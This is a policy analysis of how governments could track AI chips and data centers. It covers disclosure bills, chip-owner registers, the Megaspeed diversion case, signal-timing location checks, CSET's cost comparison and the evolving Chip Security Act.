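The disclosure rules cover power better than any other field, and analysts can estimate the number of chips in a building from its power if they know it holds AI chips. But only McIver's bill distinguishes AI data centers from others in its disclosure rules. Warner's bill does so in its tax section, which denies a tax break to many sites that use at least 20 percent of their space or capacity (the bill doesn't specify which) for AI. Companies would calculate that share for their tax returns, which the public can't read.

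None of the schemes clearly calls for disclosure of the ultimate parent company, and the American ones apply only to sites in the United States. They would therefore do almost nothing about chips diverted through Southeast Asia. They are more useful for early warning, since a 200-megawatt site is hard to miss in any of them, but officials would have to find out separately who was using it.

### Industry objections

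The Data Center Coalition, TechNet and other trade groups opposed AB 1577 in a March 2026 letter by Boender, Torres and colleagues, *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). They called monthly reports "unprecedented for any industrial sector in California" and especially burdensome for buildings with many tenants. The legislature largely met this objection by switching to annual reports. EIA estimates that its own survey takes 8.7 hours per response, or about $830 at the agency's hourly rate, which also suggests that the burden is small.

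Boender and colleagues make a more serious objection about trade secrets, arguing that competitors could use energy data to infer the size of an AI model and the hardware behind it. At a site where one developer is training one model, monthly energy figures would reveal roughly how much computing the run used, which is also why they would interest a government that wants early warning. The objection is far-fetched for a building with dozens of tenants.

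The California Chamber of Commerce added that competitors could file public records requests, and that outsiders might identify a facility by combining anonymized totals with other sources. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) replies that state law already protects trade secrets from release. This addresses the concern about records requests better than the concern about totals, because in a county with two large data centers, either operator could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

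Boender and colleagues also complain that the law singles out data centers. A town that knows only the data center's water use might reject it in favor of a factory that uses more. This is a fair point, but it is at least as good a reason to extend disclosure to other water users as to require none. Virginia's bill would have avoided the problem because it covered nearly every kind of large water user.

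### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Much of the pressure for public access comes from the way companies choose sites. A developer often approaches a county through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it reveals who will use the site. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this, such as keeping land prices down and hiding expansion plans from rivals. But officials may then negotiate tax breaks, water and power for months while the residents who will bear some of the costs don't know which company will use the site.

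Secrecy can continue after a site opens. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from getting Google's water figures, which the company regarded as a trade secret. The city gave up a year later, and the figures showed that Google's data centers were using more than a quarter of the city's water.

Supporters of disclosure disagree about how much the public needs to see. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants each state to run a public website that covers every data center, including its tax incentives and the jobs it creates. California's Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that backed AB 1577, asked only that regulators get confidential access to figures for each facility. Confidential access is enough for planning the grid, but it doesn't help residents contest a permit or judge whether their county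 made a good deal.

McIver's bill would ban nondisclosure agreements that involve a government entity or public resources. But the bill seems to cover an agreement only if it has all of the listed features, including a stated period of secrecy, so a company might escape the ban by leaving that period out.

Warner's bill would void any agreement to the extent that it blocks a required disclosure, and would protect utilities and local governments from being sued for complying. Companies could still use nondisclosure agreements for everything the bill doesn't require them to report, including who owns the chips and who the customer is. A county official could then discuss a site's water use but still be barred from naming the AI company that owns or uses the chips there.

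## Registers that follow chips from maker to owner

Disclosure laws for buildings cover power and location, but none clearly requires owners to count the chips inside. Under a chip register, the maker would record each AI chip before shipping it, and every later holder would have to report where it went. Officials could then notice thousands of missing chips without first knowing that somebody had built a cluster with them.

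### Shavit's chip-owner directory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the records.

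The sample can be small because a large run uses many chips and the inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint about every ten days, and wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. With those settings his formula comes to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 885 × C ÷ D

where C is the number of H100s the company owns and D is the length of the run in H100-days (one H100 working at full speed for a day). A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 116,000 H100-days, so inspectors would need to examine around 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000. Strictly, this works for runs at least twice as large as the rules allow, because fingerprints from the first half of such a run don't show a violation.

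These inspections depend on a complete list of the company's chips. Suppose the company declares 93,000 of its 100,000 chips and trains on the other 7,000, which could finish the run in 17 days at full speed. Inspectors could examine every declared chip and find no evidence of the run. They would also check the serial number of each chip they sampled to confirm that the company hadn't secretly resold it.

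To build the directory, an international group of governments would count the chips leaving the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or finer, the kind that efficient AI training needs. The next steps, cutting the wafers and packaging the chips, take place at more sites, so the group would also have to track shipments between them. If anything went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its serial number to that owner. Shavit would exempt the few individuals who buy data center chips.

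He estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. His estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The world's stock probably passed that capacity during 2026, so catching such runs would now take more inspectors.

### International versions

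Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international registry, with chipmakers, sellers and resellers reporting each transfer. They want every chip to carry a physical identifier but leave open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Makers already give chips serial numbers, so a register could start with those. A number that nobody can copy onto another chip is harder to make and would probably require a secret cryptographic key inside the chip.

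*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose first phase is a registry of this kind. Members would eventually promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training runs. They could also share limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud computing jobs, which would provide some of the information missing from a list of owners.

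An international non-profit could run the register instead of a treaty organization. Companies would open accounts and prove their identity once, and buyer and seller would both confirm each transfer within about a week. Cloud providers would record rentals too. A non-profit could start sooner than a treaty organization because it would need only a few chipmakers to cooperate, but it would need governments to enter buildings and punish false entries. Recording rentals also seems ambitious when customers rent chips by the hour, and it would duplicate much of the work of customer checks.

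Most work on treaties borrows from nuclear safeguards, under which governments keep accounts of nuclear material and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies this to AI chips. Data centers and storage sites would report the chips they held, inspectors would look for undeclared chips and signs of tampering, and cameras would record chips in transit. Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. He adds in a footnote that enforcing a treaty among several countries also requires knowing who broke it. Shavit's rule about the most recent holder would help by giving investigators a place to start. Later work, such as Baker and co-authors' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*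 (2025), deals mainly with checking what declared chips are computing.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed proposal, and combines a list of sites with a record of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of their chips, giving the type, quantity, location, network links and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Before transferring any chips, the country would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Monitoring of new chips would begin with the fabrication of the processors and their memory.

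Such declarations have precedents in arms control. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged lists of their largest warships, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to share the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. Chips are harder to follow because companies buy and sell them far more often than navies sell battleships.

The draft is inconsistent about small sales. Its text requires notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", which would include one laboratory selling a single H100 to another. Scher and colleagues describe a more workable rule in their notes. They chose not to require registration of every loose chip, and governments need only make a reasonable effort to monitor such sales.

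### The life of one entry

In the hypothetical cluster in Malaysia, an American company owns the chips and a Singaporean company runs the facility. When one of those chips is made, its maker enters the serial number, model and factory in the register. The maker then sells the chip to a server builder in Taiwan, which puts it into a server with seven others and sells the server to the American company. The register needs to record both transfers, and the buyer should confirm each one. Otherwise, a seller could remove a chip from its own account by naming a buyer that never received it.

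The record of each transfer also needs both a delivery address and a billing address. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from Singapore reached $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, ten times as much as two years earlier. But Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it sends the invoice, and it said that shipments to customers in Singapore made up only 2 percent of its annual revenue. A register based on invoices would have listed many chips in the wrong country.

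When the server arrives, the owner adds the site and the operator to the entry. The server builder should already have recorded which chips are in which server, because individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete machines, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. If the owner later sells the server, the buyer confirms the purchase and the entries for all eight chips change. An owner that does not report the sale remains responsible for the chips.

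When a chip breaks, the owner sends it back for repair and gets a replacement with a different serial number, so two entries in the register change even though the cluster stays the same size. The old chip might work again after a repair. Scher and colleagues therefore treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until somebody certifies its destruction under supervision, and they ban the resale of its parts without permission. These rules are strict, but otherwise the easiest way to remove a working chip from the register would be to report it as scrapped.

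### Reconciling the accounts

A register is most useful when officials compare the maker's records with everyone else's. Suppose they find the following for one model of chip:

| Record | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped by the maker | 100,000 |
| Declared by owners | 93,000 |
| Recorded as scrapped | 2,000 |
| Left to explain | 5,000 |

There could be ordinary explanations for most of the 5,000 chips. Perhaps 2,600 are in distributors' warehouses, 1,400 are on their way to buyers and 300 are being repaired. The register shows that the other 700 all went to one reseller, which has since closed. At $34,000 each, those 700 cost about $24 million. On the assumptions used earlier, they would need a little over two months to perform as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Investigators could search for the 700 serial numbers and question the reseller's former managers.

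Officials couldn't do this with totals alone. If a seller and a buyer both declared the same 1,000 chips, the declarations would cover only 92,000 different chips and the actual gap would be 6,000. Matching serial numbers would reveal the duplicates.

The bigger practical problem is the delay between a chip's sale and its use. An estimated 4 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. A register of only installed chips would have omitted these, a gap six times as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China. To find the smuggled chips, the register would have to include warehouses, freight companies and server builders. Errors would matter too, since mistakes in 1 percent of entries would affect around 200,000 H100-equivalents.

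Accounts that balance may still be false, because an owner can keep declaring chips that it shipped to China last year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and possible within a year. That seems right for collecting the declarations, but checking them requires inspections or signals from the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that without routine checks, tracking could become "symbolic rather than operational".

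### Old chips, foreign chips and reasons to join

Millions of chips would already be in use when a new register began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate. He concluded that his scheme could not reliably detect training runs small enough for a developer to do entirely on untracked chips.

Sales growth slightly reduces the problem of chips sold before a register begins. If quarterly sales kept doubling every nine months, a register of new chips alone would cover half of all capacity ever sold after nine months and three-quarters after 18. But the old chips would still exist, and if owners failed to declare 5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the undeclared million would be enough for about ten clusters at the threshold in Biden's executive order.

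Governments would therefore need an initial inventory of chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centers. Governments could also start with the largest sites, declaring those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

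Chips made outside the register are a smaller problem for now. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult to build a secret factory that could make "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. A factory whose government refuses to take part is a more realistic worry. For example, a register run by the United States and its allies would have no reliable record of Huawei's chips. The draft treaty addresses this by including China as a founding member and halting production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor.

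China has no obvious reason to join a register that would reveal the location of its chips to the United States, but it might accept a reciprocal one. Shavit points out that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

Companies are easier to persuade because they want to buy more chips. A maker could refuse to supply or repair chips for a customer whose entries were out of date. Buyers could also pay a refundable deposit. If it were 5 percent of the price, returned in five yearly installments, a buyer would pay an extra $1,700 for a $34,000 chip and get back $340 a year. That is enough to make an honest company keep its records current, but smugglers would accept losing $1,700 on a chip if Chinese buyers were paying them a larger premium. The deposit would be more useful as a warning, since 5,000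 unclaimed refunds from one buyer would be worth investigating.

### Megaspeed and the problem of control

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company that rented chips to large Chinese technology companies, shows what a register could add and where it would fall short. According to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Bloomberg and The New York Times identified Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025.

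The United States government has confirmed only part of this account. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement on November 17, 2026 that in 2024 Commerce began investigating possible export violations, and that in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

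Investigators suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in violation of American rules, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The public evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. Tom's Hardware, relaying The New York Times, reported that BIS inspectors found servers still sealed in crates at a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in late 2024. The servers might have been awaiting shipment to China, or the data center might just have been behind schedule. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

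It is also unclear who controls the company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced its origin to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, split off its Singapore operation. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who "may have" ties to China, but it did not name a Chinese parent.

Even Huang's position is disputed. The Justice Department calls her the chief executive, but Megaspeed's corporate filings listed her as managing director for only the first eight months. Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that she was less important at Megaspeed than she claimed, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

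The answer matters because sellers needed a license to supply Megaspeed with advanced chips if its ultimate parent was in China. If the parent was elsewhere, Megaspeed could generally rent those chips to Chinese customers without a license until November 2026. *MegaSpeed*, a review of cloud providers by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as the company's main customer. Even if that is right, it wouldn't by itself show that any chips had gone to China.

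A register would have helped most with tracking the chips themselves. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia told American officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If the partners had recorded every sale by serial number, officials could have totaled the sales themselves and known which chips to look for at each site.

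A register could also have flagged later deliveries. According to Malaysian import data that Stanciuc also cites, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, for about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says it had stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed five months earlier. Senator Cotton's office wrote in an October 2025 letter that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer. These accounts could all be true if a server builder delivered chips it had bought earlier. A register would have required the builder to name Megaspeed as the buyer, and officials could have asked about the sale at once.

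But the owner field would still have read "Megaspeed International, Singapore", which was accurate but of little use to officials, because a register can record every sale of a chip without showing who controls the company that ends up with it. A field for the ultimate parent would help only if somebody investigated the answer.

### What exporters already report

American exporters already file something like a first-sale entry. They submit an electronic declaration if a shipment needs a license or contains more than $2,500 worth of one type of product. The declaration lists the product, quantity, value, destination and recipient. A license application also names the end user.

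These declarations have no field for a chip's serial number, and they don't cover goods that never pass through the United States. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, where companies also build many of the servers. A server can therefore go from Taiwan to Malaysia without an American declaration, even though American export rules apply to it.

The 2026 remote access rule fills some of this gap by requiring a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The requirement also covers shipments from third countries and transfers within the five. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, sellers need only file reports.

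BIS should therefore hear about nearly every lawful delivery to the five countries. A seller supplying a Malaysian cloud company would apply for a license, while one supplying Microsoft's data center in Malaysia would report the delivery instead. Which requirement applies depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, which remains unclear in the Megaspeed case. However, confirming that a buyer belongs to Microsoft should be easier than ruling out a hidden Chinese owner.

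BIS could turn these filings into the start of a register by asking for serial numbers and requiring updates when owners install, move or scrap the chips. The register would still cover only a small part of the world's AI chips. Most end up in the United States, and a sale between American companies for domestic use isn't an export, so nobody has to report it to BIS.

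## Checking where chips are after sale

Officials can't tell from a register alone whether an owner has already sent the chips it declares to China. They could check by asking somebody reliable to confirm where the chips are, sending inspectors to count them, or timing the chips' reply to a signal, since a quick reply can't come from far away.

### How many chips go missing

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The dispute is now mostly about how many chips are being smuggled.

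Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner how researchers arrive at estimates like the 660,000 H100-equivalents and 450,000 chips cited earlier. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips moved in those schemes give a minimum. Researchers then model how much smuggling has gone undetected, and the total depends heavily on what they assume about that share. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling went undetected, and a million if 90 percent did.

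The think tank CNAS (2023) forecast from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips per year, so the recent estimates are toward the top of its range. FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $34,000 each, that is about 29,000 chips, or 118,000 a year. This is about half the rate implied by 450,000 chips in two years, but reporters would not have found every shipment.

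Smugglers use several routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through transshipment in Southeast Asia. A location check could reveal that those chips had left their approved country.

### Owner attestation

The cheapest check is a signed statement from the owner. The owner compares its chips with a list of serial numbers and certifies that all of them are at the declared address. The statement can give locations down to the rack, and it costs very little because owners already keep inventories.

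An owner's attestation may be a lie, and inventory software has much the same problem because the owner controls what goes into it. An attestation is useful mainly because a false one can lead to penalties. Microsoft would take those penalties seriously, but a shell company that expects to close next year would not. Attestation therefore works best for the owners least likely to smuggle. It is still somewhat useful because officials can accept the statements of large, well-known companies and spend their time checking everyone else.

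### On-site inventory

An inspector can establish exactly which building a chip is in. The inspector should pick serial numbers at random from the owner's declared list and ask to see those chips, because a sample picked from the racks can't include any that are missing.

The sample can be small if many chips are missing. If an owner declares 5,000 chips but has secretly sold 500 of them, an inspector who asks to see 30 at random has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one that is gone. If the owner has sold only 50, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

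The main costs of inspections are labor and travel. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and recommends them for high-risk exports. BIS has a small budget (the administration requested $450 million for all of its work in fiscal year 2027), so Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some inspections. Auditors could also direct a video tour from their offices. This would be cheaper, but an owner could stage the tour or use AI to generate the video.

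An inspection shows only where the chips were that day. An owner with a week's notice could borrow servers from another site or move incriminating ones out. It could also sell the inspected chips between visits.

### Signal timing

Signal timing uses a server at a known place, called a landmark. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
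3. The chip sends the signed number back, and the landmark stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and converts the time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing the reply in advance. A computer near the landmark can't answer for the chip either, unless it has the chip's key. Without the key, it would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the reply.

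The calculation is simple. If the chip is at distance d and signals travel at speed v, the signal needs at least 2d ÷ v to get there and back. The measured time t can't be shorter than that, so

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels at about 200 km per millisecond. If a request and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away at that speed. An owner trying to cheat could build a radio or laser link, which carries signals through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore use the higher speed and conclude that the chip is within 1,500 km.

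Real replies are slower than this minimum because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues and the chip needs time to sign the number. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fiber bound, so delay makes a chip look farther away than it is. A chip 100 km from the landmark could answer in one millisecond over a perfect cable, but if the network adds nine more, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because the owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. The owner can add delay, however, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

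This is good enough to confirm a region in many places. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the hypothetical cluster in Malaysia in 5 milliseconds. The chips must then be within 500 km of the landmark, or 750 km on the cautious assumption. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even through air. The 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the rest of mainland China, though it doesn't show which building in Malaysia holds the chips.

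Chips in Hanoi are harder to check because the city is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. On the cautious assumption, a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within one millisecond, and ordinary network delay might cause an honest owner's chips to fail. Officials would probably need to inspect data centers in northern Vietnam instead.

Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. But to distinguish two buildings 1 km apart, the system would have to measure differences of 10 millionths of a second, and ordinary network delays vary by much more. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a timing difference of about a third of a millisecond.

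GPS is far more precise than timing, but its signals are weak inside a data center and an owner can feed false ones to the receiver. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that set out the timing method, argues that timing is much harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Timing could have helped in this case. Russia is more than 2,000 km from Delhi, so a landmark in India would have stopped getting fast replies from those chips, or would never have had any.

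### How signal timing fails

Smugglers can disconnect chips from the internet, so a timing system has to treat a failure to respond as a warning sign. But chips that haven't been smuggled also stop responding during repairs and network failures. If 5 million chips were abroad and 0.1 percent of them failed to respond on a given day, the system would flag 5,000. Someone would have to clear nearly all of them, though ignoring short gaps could reduce the number.

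A copied key is a more serious problem, because it produces a false confirmation. If a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer location checks correctly while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to do this. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, a method that re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. A global system would need to distinguish millions of chips, and even a 0.1 percent error rate would misidentify 1,000 out of every million.

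The system also can't check chips that aren't running. Avellar points out that it provides little information during shipping and storage, when many chips disappear. It could not have shown whether the sealed crates that inspectors found at Megaspeed's data center were meant for installation or for shipment to China. Physical trackers can help. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. But smugglers can remove the trackers they find, and officials have to suspect a shipment before they put one in.

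Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is correct, but location checks still help against smuggling. Remote rental is a separate problem, which customer checks address.

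### CSET's comparison

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the main methods: physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, signal timing and guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

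The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The scenarios all came from one model, so any mistake in its structure would affect all of them. The direction of the result is still plausible because landmarks are mostly a fixed cost, whereas inspectors have to visit more sites as owners install more chips.

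CSET describes the cost of a timing system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system could be set up and run for several years for less than $1 million. CSET has a more secure and elaborate system in mind, but either would probably cost little per chip. Even at $50 million a year, a system covering 5 million chips would cost $10 per chip each year, compared with $34,000 for an H100.

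It is harder to tell how much smuggling a timing system would prevent. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The main argument for a timing system is therefore the leads it is expected to produce, and BIS would need enough staff to follow them up.

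CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule that lets companies choose their own method. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best. One organization should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, a seller could consider a chip the buyer's responsibility while the buyer ignored it.

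CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in investigating its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require many of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks' office. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills, a step that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls significant.

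On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill, formally the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and would require a mechanism for checking whether AI chips exported for data centers have been diverted. The bill would also require licenses when companies from China and other countries of concern remotely use advanced chips abroad above a certain scale, putting something like the 2026 remote access rule into law.

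On December 9, the House Rules Committee had the bill on its agenda, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The president would then have to sign it before it became law.

The most detailed recent version of the Chip Security Act is the one Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defense bill in June. The negotiators may have changed details since then. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists these mechanisms:

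- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- signal timing through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't gone to a prohibited country

An American company that attests must also certify that it has continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data center in Malaysia. A Malaysian rental company would need the Secretary's approval to attest.

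The Secretary could vary the mechanisms by region and company. Commerce could, for example, use attestations for American cloud providers, inspections near the Chinese border and signal timing for everyone else. It could also comply without using signal timing anywhere, so calling the act a tracking mandate overstates what the June text requires.

The requirements weakened in several steps. The table compares the May 2025 bill, the committee's March 2026 version and the June amendment. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) compares the first two.

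| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far the requirement goes | Mechanisms required before export | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
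| First study of better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring the better mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

In August 2025, a draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had already extended the first deadline to one year, but it still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The June 2026 text instead requires one that makes it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, which an audit can do.

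The change from a required to an optional reporting rule may matter most. Signal timing is informative mainly when chips fail to respond. If nobody has to report those failures to BIS, a company could leave them unexplained for months. Commerce could still write the reporting rule, and it would have little reason to set up the mechanisms without one.

If the president signed the June text on December 20, 2026, Commerce would have until July 18, 2027 to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to use, and until September 16 to propose regulations. The final rule and the requirement would be due by December 20, 2027. The first study of better mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and Commerce would have up to two more years to require them.

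Rehman objects that these periods are too long, and the growth in chip sales supports this objection. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the chips sold during the first year would have more computing capacity than all the chips sold before then. The deadlines are maximums, though, so Commerce could act sooner.

Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. This is a fair criticism, since inspections depend largely on surprise. The June text does not stop Commerce from requiring short-notice visits, but until Commerce requires them, an exporter could argue that an annual visit by appointment is enough.

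The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would cover chips already abroad only if they changed hands or moved again. Chips in the United States are exempt, so a smuggler could buy chips there that had no active mechanism and ship them illegally. This gap would be smaller if Nvidia put the same firmware on every chip.

Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current end user, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others to provide the information. It would not have to do so, but Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory because the records would help verify future treaties.

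A waiver would be difficult to get because the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers could not deal with competition from uncovered foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the MIT Technology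 Review interview in which he said this.

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He supports the bill, he said Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. His account also doesn't directly contradict the association, because a company can be confident it can build something nobody has tested at scale.

Nvidia's own product is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would be unlikely to require this if it thought the technology was infeasible.

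But the tool has limits. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them are B200s, they make up only a little over 1 percent of the capacity chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to companies that refuse. The signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100s and H200s already in use. Fleet Intelligence also relies on data from the chip and its owner, so it is not the independent system of landmarks that CSET recommends.

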